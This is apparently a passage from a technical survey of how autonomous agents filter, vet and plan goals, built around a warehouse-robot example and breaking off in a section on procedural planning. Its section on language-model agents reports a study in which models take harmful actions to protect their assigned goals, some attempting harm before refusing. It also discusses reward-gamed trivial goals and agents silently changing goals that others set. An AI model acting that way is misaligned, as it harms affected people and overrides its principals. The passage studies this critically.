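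Like the compatibility filter of Bratman and colleagues, this filter saves effort only if using it takes less work than deliberating, so the agent has to compute insistence with little computation. A full comparison of goals is impractical. Norman points out that finding the best combination of goals to attend to is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves all such problems quickly as the number of goals grows. For the robot, a simple rule might be a short table that gives a spill an insistence of 5, or 9 if there are people nearby. This rule will sometimes be wrong. For example, it would give 5 to both a puddle of water in an empty aisle and a patch of oil at a blind corner, although the oil is more dangerous.

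If the filter lets a trivial goal through, deliberation can dismiss it in little time, but holding back an urgent goal is as serious as never proposing it. The designer should therefore set the threshold somewhat low if the agent has time to spare.

### Perturbance

The same mechanism can also distract the agent from work it has decided to do. Beaudoin and colleagues call a state "perturbance" when insistent motives disrupt deliberation, or tend to, and would do so even if the agent tried to prevent it. *Towards a Design-Based Analysis of Emotional Episodes* (Wright, Sloman and Beaudoin, 1996) describes perturbance as a partial or total loss of control of attention, and uses it to analyse human grief. Beaudoin and colleagues extend the idea to the early stage of romantic love and suggest it could also help explain worry and obsession.

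The robot can get into such a state without emotions. Suppose its sensor keeps detecting the spill, and each time the simple rule creates the cleaning goal with an insistence above the threshold. The robot considers the goal for 30 seconds, correctly decides to leave it until after the delivery, and returns to work until the next sensor reading interrupts it. After 40 such interruptions, the robot has used up its 20 spare minutes.

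Sloman and Monica Croucher argued in 1981 that future robots would have human-like emotional states of this sort even if nobody designed emotions into them. Beaudoin and colleagues likewise hold that certain classes of agents will necessarily be subject to perturbance. The reasoning is that emergencies must be able to interrupt deliberation whether or not deliberation has approved the interruption, so deliberation cannot fully control what interrupts it. This argument is based on design requirements, and Wright and colleagues explicitly do not claim that their architecture is part of the causal structure of the human mind. The argument does seem right about the trade-off. A designer could end the 40 interruptions by letting the robot silence any goal for any length of time, but the robot could then also silence a fire warning by mistake.

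### Norman's alarms

Norman thought Beaudoin's filter left out an important factor, time. A goal that matters a great deal on Thursday may not be worth considering on Monday, or once its deadline has passed. He therefore put each goal inside an "alarm" whose intensity changes over time. The goal reaches the planner only when the alarm goes off.

The intensity depends on the information stored with the goal. Let M be the goal's importance, t₁ the time before which there is no point in acting, and t₂ the last moment at which the agent can start and still meet the deadline, which is the deadline minus the estimated duration. The intensity at time t is

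- 0 before t₁,
- M·(t − t₁)/(t₂ − t₁) between t₁ and t₂,
- M from t₂ onwards.

The alarm goes off when its intensity exceeds the current threshold. Suppose cleaning the spill has an importance of 8 and people will next use aisle 3 at 15:30. Cleaning takes 15 minutes, so t₂ is 15:15, and the intensity rises from 0 at 14:01 to 8 at 15:15. If the threshold is 7 while the robot is delivering pallets, the goal does not interrupt the robot. At 14:40, when the fourth pallet reaches the dock, the intensity is about 4.2. If the threshold now drops to 4 because the robot is less busy, the alarm goes off at a convenient time.

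The example also shows how much depends on the duration estimate. After making the delivery and returning to the charger, the robot has only 2 units of charge. Cleaning takes 5, so it must first recharge for 15 minutes, which means it needs to start by 15:00. If the threshold had stayed at 7, the alarm would have gone off at about 15:06, too late to finish by 15:30. Norman acknowledges that the agent has to estimate the duration before it has made a plan, and that an underestimate can make it miss a deadline it could have met.

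When the system holds back a goal, it must still pass on the observation that prompted it. The robot can safely postpone considering whether to clean the spill, but its planned route still runs through aisle 3, so the component that checks the route needs the observation at 14:01.

The system moves an alarm earlier if the robot has already committed to other work near the deadline, or if the system detects a danger that would make the goal take longer. A good opportunity raises the intensity straight to its maximum. For example, the robot may already be in the office for another reason and can check the order book without a special trip.

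When an alarm goes off, the agent has three options. It can activate the goal, which passes it to the planner and deletes the alarm. It can delete the alarm without acting, for instance because the customer has cancelled. Or it can leave the goal for later, and the system temporarily lowers the intensity, which Norman calls mitigation. The intensity then rises again, faster the closer the agent is to t₂. Mitigation would prevent most of the 40 interruptions in the spill example if the system recognized each new report as the same spill instead of creating a new alarm. In an earlier version, described in Norman and Long's *Alarms*, the alarm remained after the goal was activated and also reminded the agent to reconsider goals it had already taken up.

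The system adjusts the threshold automatically. It estimates how much of the agent's time existing plans already take up, giving more weight to near-term commitments, and works out how often alarms should go off. If they go off too often, it raises the threshold by a small step, and if they go off too rarely, it lowers it.

The threshold also has a ceiling, equal to a weighted average of the importance of the actions in the agent's current plan, so that a trivial task cannot block important goals. Norman gives the example of Dudley, the hero of an old melodrama, who is eating lunch when he notices that Nell is tied to the railway tracks. However busy he is with lunch, the threshold cannot rise above the importance of lunch, so the goal of saving Nell gets through. When he is busy saving Nell, the threshold can rise high enough to keep out the thought of lunch.

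### A day in the simulated warehouse

Norman tested the mechanism on 23 hours of warehouse work, from 06:00 on Monday to 05:00 on Tuesday. The robot began with one active goal, tidying room C, and 28 others held in alarms. Saving stock from a broken freezer had an importance of 12, recharging and most customer orders had 10, temperature and order-book checks had 8, restocking had 7, and tidying had 5.

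| Time | Threshold | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 06:00 | 5 | Seven alarms went off. The robot activated four goals and left three for later. |
| 09:30 | 7 | The robot was in the office to recharge and took the opportunity to check the order book. |
| 11:00 | 7.5 | The threshold reached its highest value. Two checks with an importance of 8 still got through. |
| 14:05 | 5.5 | The goal of saving the stock in room A got through, with an intensity of 6. |
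| 20:00 | 5 | Tidying room E got through, six hours after its alarm had reached full intensity. |
| Tuesday 02:00 | 3 | Four temperature checks got through at about half their full intensity. |

The rescue at 14:05 combined several sources of goals. A recurring rule had produced the goal of checking the temperature in room A. During the check, the robot found a freezer fault and generated a new goal with an immediate start time. The alarm went from 0 to 6 in five minutes, and the stock was safe by 15:00.

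The robot did less well with room E. The room's alarm reached its full intensity of 5 at 14:00, but the threshold stayed above 5 until the evening. Norman presents this as the mechanism working as intended, since the robot had customers' orders to prepare. The listing gives two deadlines for the tidying, 16:00 on Monday and 03:00 on Tuesday. The earlier one fits the timing of the alarm, and the robot missed it by many hours. Leaving a room untidy may be acceptable if it keeps orders punctual, but the mechanism would also delay any goal whose importance somebody had set too low.

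The simulation is weak evidence that the whole mechanism works. Norman simulated the planner, the sensors and the consideration of goals by hand. The program also took the threshold at each time as an input. The simulated day therefore shows how alarms respond to a threshold that rises and falls sensibly, but not that the feedback loop would have produced those values. He also did not compare the robot with one that had no alarms or one that used a fixed threshold.

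Norman discusses experiments on a related filter by Martha Pollack and colleagues, who used a simulated test environment called Tileworld. They varied how readily a filter override let unrelated options through to deliberation. Up to a limit, agents that stuck more firmly to their current intentions performed better. Norman points out that this might be because they considered fewer options, or because the options they considered fitted their existing plans. Only the first explanation would directly support a threshold like Norman's.

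### What Norman thought was wrong with it

Norman's own criticisms are more useful to a designer than the simulation. An alarm's intensity can never exceed its goal's importance, so a goal will not surface while the threshold is higher than its importance. The agent may miss good opportunities to achieve the goal, let the deadline pass without considering it, or, worse, do something that makes it impossible. The system can detect such a danger and bring the alarm forward, but if the alarm's full intensity is still below the threshold, the agent finds out only afterwards. Norman notes that the agent could have avoided this by briefly considering the danger, without having to decide whether to take up the goal.

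Hiding goals from the planner also leads to inefficient trips. In one of Norman's examples, a robot called Robby needs to visit a job centre and collect his benefit payment from another office. The alarm for the job centre goes off only after Robby has started planning the other trip, and perhaps after he has set out, so he has to turn back. A planner given both goals from the start would have combined the trips. Norman expects such losses to be limited because the alarms leave plenty of time.

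Norman's robot doesn't use quiet periods to think about tasks that are not yet due, as people often do, because an alarm stays at zero until its start time. For example, it doesn't spend a quiet night checking whether it has enough stock for orders it can't usefully prepare until the next day.

He also lists several unfinished parts. The planner has no good way to deactivate a goal when an opportunity turns out to be false, as when Robby stops at a recharging point and finds it out of order. The agent must also reason about whether an event deserves a goal, and the alarms do not limit how often it has to do this. Finally, the system represents importance as a single number, with no account of where that number comes from. In the simulation, every tidying job has an importance of 5 because Norman gave it that value. If the importance values are wrong, the agent will concentrate on the wrong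 goals even if the rest of the mechanism works well.

### Learned goal generators

Writing rules for every motive and surprise is laborious, so researchers have tried to get agents to learn them. Aha describes a 2011 system by Powell and colleagues that learned which goal to pursue in each state by active learning, in which the learner chooses the examples it learns from. In a 2013 system by Jaidee and colleagues, each type of unit in a strategy game learned its own function for selecting goals through reinforcement learning. The designer of such a system doesn't have to specify the right goal for every situation, but still has to supply a reward or other feedback for the agent to learn from.

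Language models also removed the need to list every goal in advance, because they can propose new ones. Voyager, a 2023 Minecraft agent, was an early example, and any capable model can now do this easily. The warehouse robot could send its sensor report to a model and receive a sensible list of goals: clean the spill, warn the staff, find the leaking container, photograph the damage, check the neighbouring shelves.

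This makes flooding more likely. If the robot asks for five candidate goals every minute during its 40-minute delivery, it will receive 200. Deliberating about each one for only six seconds would use up all 20 of its spare minutes. Many of the 200 will also be the same goal in different words. Norman's replenishment rules create a new goal only when no similar one is already waiting, which is easy to check when goals have a fixed format. It is harder for a program to tell whether "mop aisle 3" and "remove the slip hazard by the shelving" are the same goal.

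Older filters can still help. The designer could have the language model fill in Norman's five entries once, when it proposes a goal, and leave a few lines of ordinary code to update the goal's intensity from then on. Asking the model to rate every pending goal again each minute would be slow, and would repeat the mistake of spending heavy computation on a filter meant to save it. The model would also take account of the circumstances when estimating importance, which Norman's robot did not do. These estimates might be wrong or inconsistent, and if the model rated most of its own proposals as important, the threshold would filter out few of them.

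Agents that learn to propose goals by reinforcement learning have a further weakness. The reward shapes their proposals, and rewards for completion, difficulty or novelty don't measure whether a goal is worth achieving. If the robot earns a reward for every goal it completes, it has an incentive to propose easy ones, such as moving one metre forward. Rewarding difficulty discourages this but may lead to goals that are hard and pointless. Rewarding novelty encourages exploration, which is useful in Minecraft but less useful in a warehouse with a 15:00 deadline.

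### How failure shows

Having too many goals is the easiest problem to recognize, because the agent spends a growing share of its time deliberating, keeps switching between tasks and finishes them late. Norman calls the extreme case cognitive overload, in which keeping track of goals and searching among them crowds out everything else. The designer can detect overload early by recording how many goals surface each hour and how much time the agent spends on goals it then rejects. If the agent rejects nearly everything that surfaces, the threshold is probably too low. If the same goal keeps returning, the problem is more likely perturbance, and raising the threshold for all goals would be the wrong fix.

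Trivial goals are harder to spot because the agent looks productive. A robot that straightens boxes all afternoon may complete more goals than one that delivers four pallets. Counting completed goals will not reveal the problem, so somebody has to judge whether a sample of them were worth pursuing.

Urgent goals that never surface leave the least evidence, because the agent's record of its deliberations looks orderly without them. The system therefore has to record the goals it held back, with their intensities and the threshold at the time. In Norman's listing, the warning sign for room E was an alarm that stayed at full intensity for six hours without going off. A goal whose deadline passes before the agent has considered it is an even clearer sign. If the records contain no trace of the goal, the proposer is at fault, and adjusting the threshold will not fix the problem.

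## Deciding which goals to adopt

Once a candidate goal has passed the attention threshold, the agent has to decide what to do with it. At 14:01 the warehouse robot has one adopted goal, the delivery, and one candidate, a clean floor in aisle 3. Four tests cover most of what can be wrong with a candidate: whether the agent can achieve it, whether it fits the agent's existing commitments, whether it is worth the time and energy it would take, and whether it is permissible. A robot with a full battery and a free afternoon might be able to mop up a chemical spill easily and still not be allowed to.

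### What each test needs to know

Vetting comes before planning in the order of the four jobs, but some of the evidence comes only from plans.

| Test | Evidence | What the agent can settle without a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Achievable | The present state, the available actions, a rough cost | It can rule some goals out, but usually needs a plan to confirm the others |
| Fits commitments | Adopted goals, with their deadlines and needs | It can compare totals; clashes between particular steps show up only in plans |
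| Worth its cost | The goal's importance, its cost, and whatever it would displace | It can use an estimate and correct it later |
| Permissible | Rules or reasons, the facts they depend on, who made the request | It can judge the goal, but has to judge the means later |

A rough estimate is safer for rejecting goals than for accepting them. If the minimum resources a goal requires exceed what the agent has, no plan can achieve it. *On the Life-Cycle of BDI Agent Goals* (Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues, 2010) describes a robot that has been searching for survivors of an air crash. It has 30 minutes of battery life left, and the place where it stopped searching is at least 15 minutes away. If the return trip takes as long, travel alone will empty the battery, so the robot can decide to recharge first without planning any of the search. An estimate that falls within the available resources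 is much weaker evidence that the goal is achievable, because the estimate may have left out an obstacle. Recognizing that a task has no solution at all is harder and belongs to planning.

Adding up separate estimates for each goal can give the wrong total. Cleaning and delivering take 33 units if the robot does the two jobs independently. If it could save 3 units by cleaning while it was passing the spill anyway, both jobs would fit into 30. When the shortfall is this small, it is worth having the planner calculate a better estimate before rejecting a goal.

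*Agent Goal Management Using Goal Operations* (Kondrakunta, Gogineni and Cox, 2022) makes the estimate with a knapsack algorithm, a standard method for choosing what to pack into a limited space. The algorithm finds the largest set of goals that the agent's resources allow, which takes less computation than planning for all of them. If the agent can expect to achieve more than 85% of its goals, the program treats its resources as sufficient. The warehouse robot can achieve only one of its two goals, so it fails this test. But the percentage gives every goal the same weight, so an agent that could achieve nine goals out of ten would pass even if the tenth was the only urgent one. The designer still needs a separate test of what each goal is worth.

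### Four answers to the spill

Recharging would solve the robot's battery problem, but it takes 15 minutes. Cleaning, recharging and delivering would take 15 + 15 + 40 = 70 minutes, and the robot has only 60 between 14:00 and the 15:00 deadline, so it cannot finish both jobs on time. It can still do something more useful than choose one job and drop the other. The times below leave out the trip to the charger.

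| Decision | Last pallet at the dock | Floor clean | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postpone the cleaning | 14:40 | About 15:10 | Nobody walking through aisle 3 before then |
| Hand the cleaning over | 14:40 | When a cleaner has time | A cleaner being available |
| Renegotiate the delivery | About 15:10 | About 14:15 | The customer accepting one late pallet |
| Reject the cleaning | 14:40 | Not by the robot | The report being false, or somebody already dealing with the spill |

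Renegotiating works because only the fourth pallet has to wait. Cleaning, bringing three pallets and returning to the charger use 27 units (5 + 18 + 4), which the battery can supply. The robot recharges until about 15:00 and then brings the last pallet.

Postponing the cleaning looks best because people are next due to use the aisle at 15:30. But this leaves liquid on the floor for more than an hour, and somebody might come early. The robot can reduce that risk by also handing over a smaller job, asking a member of staff to put up a warning sign.

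The sign is a response to a reason that was outweighed but still counts. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) illustrates this with a person who has promised to meet a friend for dinner and comes across a drowning child. Saving the child is clearly right, but the promise is still a reason to go to the dinner, and it helps explain why the person feels they owe the friend an apology. A vetting program that stores only the word "postponed" loses the reason for cleaning. If it stores that reason too, another part of the system can still act on it.

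### Changing a goal instead of dropping it

Renegotiation turns one goal into another. MIDCA, the Metacognitive Integrated Dual-Cycle Architecture, has a separate process for this. Its cognitive cycle reasons about the world, and its metacognitive cycle reasons about the agent's own reasoning. According to Aha, the cognitive cycle generates goals and the metacognitive cycle changes them. In Kondrakunta and colleagues' terms, an agent formulates a new goal when it meets an unexpected problem, and changes a goal by replacing it with one that differs as little as possible.

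Michael Cox's formal model represents each change as a function δ that takes a goal and returns a goal. Given the state s and the goal g, the agent applies a sequence of changes:

β(s, g) = δₙ(…δ₂(δ₁(g))…) = g′

If g is "four pallets at the dock by 15:00", then δ₁ might reduce the number due at 15:00 to three, and δ₂ might add a deadline of 15:10 for the fourth. A change can also delete the goal.

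Goal generation and goal change need different information. A sensor report is enough to generate the cleaning goal, but changing the delivery goal requires knowing what else the robot has taken on and how much charge it has left. Separating the two processes also makes it easier to restrict goal change, which is the riskier one when the goal came from somebody else. A robot that reduces four pallets to three without telling the customer has made the customer's decision for them. Small changes can also add up, from four pallets to three, then two, then one, even if each change is as small as possible. When other people set the goal, the robot should probably ask them about the change.

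Sometimes an agent could either formulate a new goal or change an old one. Kondrakunta and colleagues handle this with rules. The agent first rates the surprise as high or low for its effect on existing goals, for damage to the agent itself and for how often it recurs. When judging the effect on its goals, the agent treats a kind of surprise it has never met before as high-risk. The agent then goes through the rules in order:

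1. If any rating is high and resources are sufficient, formulate a new goal.
2. If all ratings are low, resources are sufficient, and selecting and changing goals would lead to different types of goal, prefer crisis goals to preservation goals, and preservation goals to ordinary tasks.
3. If they would lead to the same type, take whichever option uses fewer resources.

Under a further rule, the agent delegates when it lacks resources. The warehouse robot, with enough charge for only one of its two goals, would sensibly call a cleaner. Kondrakunta and colleagues implemented the procedure for a simulated underwater vehicle that surveys fish and for an agent that builds towers of blocks, and they report that it improved performance. Human experts supplied many of the procedure's figures, including the thresholds that separate high values from low ones.

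### Keeping track of goals that have to wait

If the robot postpones the cleaning, something has to keep the goal and bring it back. Researchers describe this with a goal life cycle, a set of states a goal can be in and the moves between them. Harland, Morley and colleagues (2014), in *An Operational Semantics for the Goal Life-Cycle in BDI Agents*, give a detailed version, which grew out of the 2010 work with the rescue robots. It has four main states:

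| State | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pending | The agent has the goal but no plan for it yet | Cleaning, at 14:01 |
| Waiting | The agent is watching a condition that it wants to keep true | Keeping at least 5 units in the battery |
| Active | The agent is pursuing the goal | The delivery |
| Suspended | The agent has set the goal aside and may return to it | A half-finished cleaning job |

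A new goal starts as Pending. When the agent activates a goal to do or achieve something, the goal becomes Active. A goal to maintain a condition becomes Waiting when activated, then Active when the condition needs attention. The agent can suspend a goal in any of these three states, and later reactivate it or return it to Pending for reconsideration. A goal can end in any state, because it has succeeded, it has failed or the agent has given it up.

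The type of goal affects when the agent can stop. Thangarajah and colleagues distinguish goals to perform a task from goals to achieve a state. If the robot's goal is to mop aisle 3, it succeeds when it finishes mopping. If the goal is a dry floor and a container is still leaking, the floor will get wet again, so the robot goes back to planning even though its first plan ran without a fault.

An agent can handle a maintenance goal reactively, by acting after the condition has failed, or proactively, by acting when it predicts that the condition will fail. The robot's delivery plan takes the battery down to 2 units, so a proactive goal of keeping at least 5 units would lead it to consider recharging at 14:00, whereas goal-driven autonomy would not.

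A life cycle lists the moves an agent can make, but not when it should make them. Thangarajah and colleagues had not yet dealt with overall deliberation or resource management, and the 2014 version relies on a deliberation function it does not specify. Their program can therefore suspend the cleaning correctly, but something else must decide that the delivery comes first.

Aha's group uses the Goal Lifecycle of Mark Roberts and colleagues, whose stages are formulate, select, expand, commit and dispatch. It shows a little more clearly where the agent makes decisions, because it attaches constraints to each goal and adds more at every stage. At *select*, for instance, the agent checks that it has the necessary resources and that the goal's prerequisites hold.

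This order gives a designer two natural places to vet goals, *select* and *commit*. At *select* the robot has only an estimate of 28 units for the delivery. After *expand* it has actual routes, and if every route that avoids aisle 3 needs more than the 2 spare units on top of that estimate, a goal that passed the first check will fail the second. The agent should then be able to send the goal back. Repeating the tests at *commit* takes little extra work, since the planner has already produced the figures.

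### Choosing among whole futures

Both life cycles follow each goal separately, which makes it hard to see how goals affect one another. *A Computationally Grounded Model for Goal Processing in BDI Agents*, by Leask, Alechina and Logan, instead presents GROVE (Goals Reified Over Valid Executions), a model that accepts every goal that users or other agents request. It then compares the different ways the agent could carry out its plans to determine which goals the agent pursues.

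Each goal has one or more traces, which are sequences of actions that its stored plans allow. GROVE merges the traces of different goals in every way that keeps each trace's steps in order, and discards any merged sequence in which one step destroys something a later step needs. It then selects the best remaining sequences using a preference ranking supplied by the designer. The agent chooses one of these that it can carry out from its present situation, performs the next action, observes the world and repeats the calculation.

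Suppose the delivery has five steps (four pallets and the return to the charger) and the cleaning has two (recharge, then clean). There are 21 ways to merge the two sequences. But the robot must be at the charger to recharge, and if it has already left, only the return step takes it there. The only possible order is then four pallets, return, recharge, clean. The robot postpones the cleaning without a separate decision by any component.

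GROVE can require a lot of computation, since two traces of 20 and 10 steps can merge in about 30 million ways. Leask and colleagues describe a perfectly rational agent and leave approximations, such as looking only a limited distance ahead, to later work. As they define it, GROVE ranks the sequences first and then checks whether the agent can start on the best ones now. Unless the ranking takes this into account, the robot could stand idle because its highest-ranked sequence was blocked, even though a slightly worse one was open.

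Leask and colleagues prove that, in an unchanging environment where actions always work, anything a GROVE agent does is also possible under the rules of Harland and colleagues. Those rules also allow some behaviour that GROVE excludes as irrational. However, GROVE lacks maintenance goals, and it keeps currently unachievable goals in case circumstances change. This is reasonable for the agent's own purposes, but a customer could wait indefinitely for a delivery that the robot accepted and never included in any sequence, so a practical system would need to report such goals.

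### Who decides what is permissible

GROVE's ranking could include moral preferences along with everything else. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026), argue against mixing the two, partly because the people a decision affects could then not challenge its moral grounds. GRACE (Governor for Reason-Aligned Containment) wraps an existing agent in a structure with three parts:

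- The Moral Module works out which types of action are permissible in the present situation, such as "protect this patient's data" or "report a risk of harm".
- The Decision-Making Module contains the original agent. It picks the concrete action that best serves the agent's purpose within those types.
- The Guard checks the concrete action before the agent performs it, and can block it and ask for another.

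The Moral Module uses rules of the form "if this fact holds, that is a reason for this type of action", together with an order of priority for conflicts. The rules are defaults in a logic developed by the philosopher John Horty, so a stronger reason can override a rule without deleting it. The rules do not have to be complete at the start. A Moral Advisor, who may be a person or a committee, watches the agent. When the agent acts wrongly, the advisor names the type of action it should have taken and the fact that was the reason for that action.

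The extended version of *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* illustrates this process with a hypothetical AI therapy assistant. The assistant starts with two rules, to protect private data and to follow a patient's explicit wishes, and the second takes priority. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The message reveals the patient's location, which is private, and contains no explicit wish, so only the privacy rule applies and the assistant does nothing. The advisor objects that the assistant should have reported a foreseeable risk of harm. The Moral Module adds reporting such risks as a third rule and ranks it above the privacy rule, the only one that had applied.

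In a second message with the same content, the patient also asks the assistant not to intervene. Reporting now outranks privacy, but nobody has ranked reporting against the patient's wishes. The Moral Module therefore passes on both options as permissible, and the Decision-Making Module chooses between them. It proposes a phone call to report the risk, and the Guard checks, for example, that the number belongs to an emergency service.

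This example shows well how a few cases can build up a set of rules. It also exposes a weakness, because the most serious conflict goes back to the opaque component whose moral judgments GRACE was supposed to make unnecessary. The advisor could settle the conflict afterwards, for the next patient. For such decisions, a designer might prefer a rule that sends any unranked conflict to a person.

Knoks and Slavkovik give a philosophical argument for designs of this general kind. They favour systems that can explain an overall verdict, such as "permissible", by the individual reasons that contribute to it. This is difficult with a single reward number, which allows only one kind of consideration for or against an action. If the warehouse robot refused to clean up a liquid that turned out to be water, an engineer could see what to correct from the reason "unknown liquid, so leave it to trained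 staff", but not from a score of −3.

### What the tests have shown

Jahn and colleagues describe two proof-of-concept programs but are still building the full system, so they have not yet measured how much moral guidance reduces performance or how well the system learns from real people. The most detailed results come from an earlier version, described in Dargasz's *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025), in which an agent delivers packages across a narrow bridge in a small grid world. Some people stand in its way on the bridge, and others sometimes fall into the water. A program acting as the moral judge taught the agent not to push anyone off the bridge, to rescue anyone in the water, and to put rescue first.

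In 1,000 test runs, the agent made every delivery. Somebody fell into the water in 631 runs, and the agent carried out the rescue each time. Its two duties conflicted in 44 runs, and it pushed people off the bridge 44 times. The equal counts suggest that it broke the rule against pushing only when its priorities required it.

Dargasz compared this agent with a second one that learned from a single reward combining the delivery with both duties. On the same map, the second agent also made all 1,000 deliveries, rescued people in all 874 runs in which somebody fell in, and pushed nobody. The explicit priority made the first agent's behaviour predictable, but the second agent got better results, which suggests that the first agent's 44 pushes were unnecessary.

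The rule-based agent was easier to adapt when the surroundings changed. After Dargasz moved the place where people fell in, a single-reward agent made only 61 rescues in 791 runs with somebody in the water. It needed a newly calculated reward and complete retraining, while the rule-based agent needed retraining only in the part that performs rescues. On a somewhat larger map, calculating the reward took more than two hours and did not finish in that time.

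The rule-based agent also ignored probabilities. In a version where people drowned quickly, it failed to save most of them, yet still ranked rescue above not pushing others into the water. Whether an action is permissible sometimes depends on how likely it is to work, which a rule based only on present facts can't take into account. In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025) evaluate whole sequences of actions under several moral theories at once. Their example is whether to steal insulin for someone who needs it. Such a permission test needs candidate plans, so it has to come after planning has begun.

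### When a rule misdescribes the action

Another objection to rules about types of action is that a concrete action can fit many descriptions. Jahn and colleagues acknowledge this, citing the philosopher Donald Davidson's observation that the same movement may be moving a finger, pulling a trigger and committing murder. Someone has to specify that dialling a particular number counts as "report the risk", and an error there can defeat a good rule. Suppose the warehouse robot has permission to keep people away from the spill, and does so by parking across the aisle. The Guard confirms that people can no longer reach the liquid. If the robot is also blocking a fire exit, the Guard will detect this only if someone has given it a rule about exits and a way to identify them.

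Dargasz's agent had this kind of problem even in its tiny world. It reached the same moral conclusions as the judge but interpreted them differently. For the judge, not pushing people meant staying off the bridge, or standing still on it, while somebody else was there. The agent had learned from a reward that penalized only actual pushes, so it walked onto the bridge and avoided collisions. The judge also expected it to rescue whoever had fallen in first, but it went to the nearest person. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024), which sets out an early form of the approach, defines a type of action as the set of all courses of action that realize it. The definition is clear but doesn't explain how an agent could learn which courses of action belong in the set.

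*Mechanical Conscience* (2026) makes a related complaint about "ethical governors", components that restrict what an autonomous system may do, and counts GRACE among them. These governors evaluate single actions or short plans, so they can miss harm that builds up gradually. For example, leaving a spill for another ten minutes may be acceptable each time, but after six such decisions it has been there for an hour. GRACE partly addresses this because it can express requirements that extend over time, but its Guard still has to evaluate each action before the outcome of the whole sequence is known. *Mechanical Conscience* proposes adding a running total of how far the agent has departed from acceptable behaviour.

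Rules about goals are still useful despite these objections, but a permissible goal does not guarantee permissible actions, so the agent has to apply the permission test again to the plan.

### Language-model agents that decline

A language-model agent may object to a task even if it has no separate component for vetting, because training has given most current models some tendency to refuse harmful requests. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) examines whether that tendency holds once the agent has a goal to protect.

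In these experiments, a model works in a simulated environment by calling tools. Something threatens its assigned goal, and one available action would protect the goal but cause harm. The model can instead take a harmless action or refuse by ending the task with the status "declined". The harmful action requires identifiers that appear only in the text of certain messages, so the model cannot take it without having read the facts. The researchers also varied how much the model had to work out for itself. In the easiest version, a note points it towards the harmful action. A harder version removes the note, and the hardest also leaves all the messages unopened, so the model has to find the facts first.

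Some models attempted the harmful action early on, then refused. Outside a simulation, such a refusal could come too late, since a model cannot take back a message it has sent. This is a reason to vet goals before the first tool call and outside the model. Early vetting will not catch every harmful goal, because in the hardest version the goal looks harmless until the agent opens its messages, so the agent needs to repeat the permission test when it learns something relevant.

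The problem of description also arose in the experiments. The researchers reviewed cases where assessments of a model's behaviour disagreed, and found that several of the disagreements arose because an automated judge had counted a polite request as a threat. A vetting program that makes the same mistake would block harmless actions.

An agent might also need responses other than refusal. The warehouse robot's best response to the spill was to postpone one job and ask somebody for help with part of it, which an agent that can only carry on or decline cannot do. If designers want an agent to question a goal, they have to give it a way to send the question, somebody who will answer, and a rule for what to do while it waits.

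## Working out the means

Suppose the robot has decided to deliver all four pallets first and clean the floor later. It still needs a sequence of actions that gets the pallets to the dock, and the route it chose at 14:00 runs through a wet aisle. It could look up a stored plan, search for a new one, combine the two methods, or set off with only part of a plan. More recently, designers have also used language models for planning.

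### A planning task and a valid plan

Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, use the standard definition from classical planning. A planning task has five parts, ⟨S, A, γ, s₀, G⟩:

- S is the set of possible states of the world.
- A is the set of actions.
- γ is the transition function. If the preconditions of action a hold in state s, then γ(s, a) is the state that results. If they do not hold, γ(s, a) has no value and the action is inapplicable.
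- s₀ is the initial state.
- G is the set of states in which the goal holds.

A plan a₁, …, a_T passes through the states s₁, …, s_T, where sₜ = γ(sₜ₋₁, aₜ). The plan is executable if each action aₜ is applicable in sₜ₋₁. It is valid if it is executable and s_T is in G. Payne's test of a correct plan has the same form but uses the agent's beliefs instead of the states of an explicit model.

Two of the robot's actions look like this:

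```
bring(pallet, aisle)
  preconditions: pallet in storage; aisle dry;
                 battery at least 6; time no later than 14:50
  effects:       pallet at dock; battery falls by 6;
                 10 minutes pass

clean(aisle)
  preconditions: aisle wet; battery at least 5
  effects:       aisle dry; battery falls by 5;
                 15 minutes pass
```

A third action, *return*, uses 4 units and takes the robot to the charger. The goal is to have four pallets at the dock and the robot at the charger. At 14:01 aisle 3 is wet, so the plan from 14:00 fails at its first action, *bring(pallet 1, aisle 3)*, which requires a dry aisle. Suppose aisle 4 is dry and a trip through it takes the same time and charge as one through aisle 3. A plan that brings each pallet through aisle 4 and then returns is valid and leaves 2 units in the battery.

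If aisle 4 were closed, a planner could use cleaning as a means of delivering the pallets, because aisle 3 must be dry and *clean(aisle 3)* dries it. Cleaning and then bringing four pallets would take 55 minutes and 29 units of charge, so the last pallet would arrive at 14:56. But the robot would have only 1 unit left, which is too little to get back to the charger. Recharging on the way would make the last pallet late, so the task would have no valid plan. If the designer had forgotten to include the return in the goal, the planner would have found a valid plan that left the robot stranded at the dock.

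### Planning from first principles

Planning from first principles means building a plan from descriptions of single actions. One simple method is breadth-first search, in which the planner tries every applicable action from the initial state, then from each resulting state, and so on. The first valid plan it finds is the shortest. If it runs out of new states without reaching the goal, no plan exists.

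The number of sequences grows quickly with the number of pallets. If both aisles were dry, the robot could bring its four pallets in 24 different orders and choose between two aisles each time, which gives 24 × 2⁴ = 384 sequences. With ten pallets there would be about 3.7 billion. A good planner avoids checking most of them, for instance by merging orders that lead to the same state, but the growth remains a problem in less regular tasks.

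The planner can find combinations of actions that nobody thought of in advance, and it can consider the whole job before the robot moves. It gives the reviewer a complete plan made of single actions with known preconditions, so the reviewer can check every step. The quality of the plan depends on how good the action descriptions are.

### Selecting from a plan library

In *Reactive Reasoning and Planning* (1987), Georgeff and Lansky objected to relying on this method alone. Planners of the time usually worked out a whole plan before acting, however urgent the situation. The search was slow, and much of the information about how best to reach a goal became available only along the way. A driver heading to the airport, for example, chooses a lane after seeing the traffic. Planners also made no use of procedures that people already knew. Faster computers have since weakened the objection about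 speed, but a planner still can't use information the agent doesn't have yet.

Their alternative was the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), which they tested on Flakey, a mobile robot at the research institute SRI International. PRS has a library of procedures called knowledge areas. Each has an invocation condition, which describes when the procedure is useful, and a body, which describes its steps. The steps are mostly subgoals, and the body can include loops and conditional branches. PRS works roughly as follows:

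1. It compares its current goals and beliefs with the invocation conditions and finds the relevant procedures.
2. It chooses one and adds it to its current intentions.
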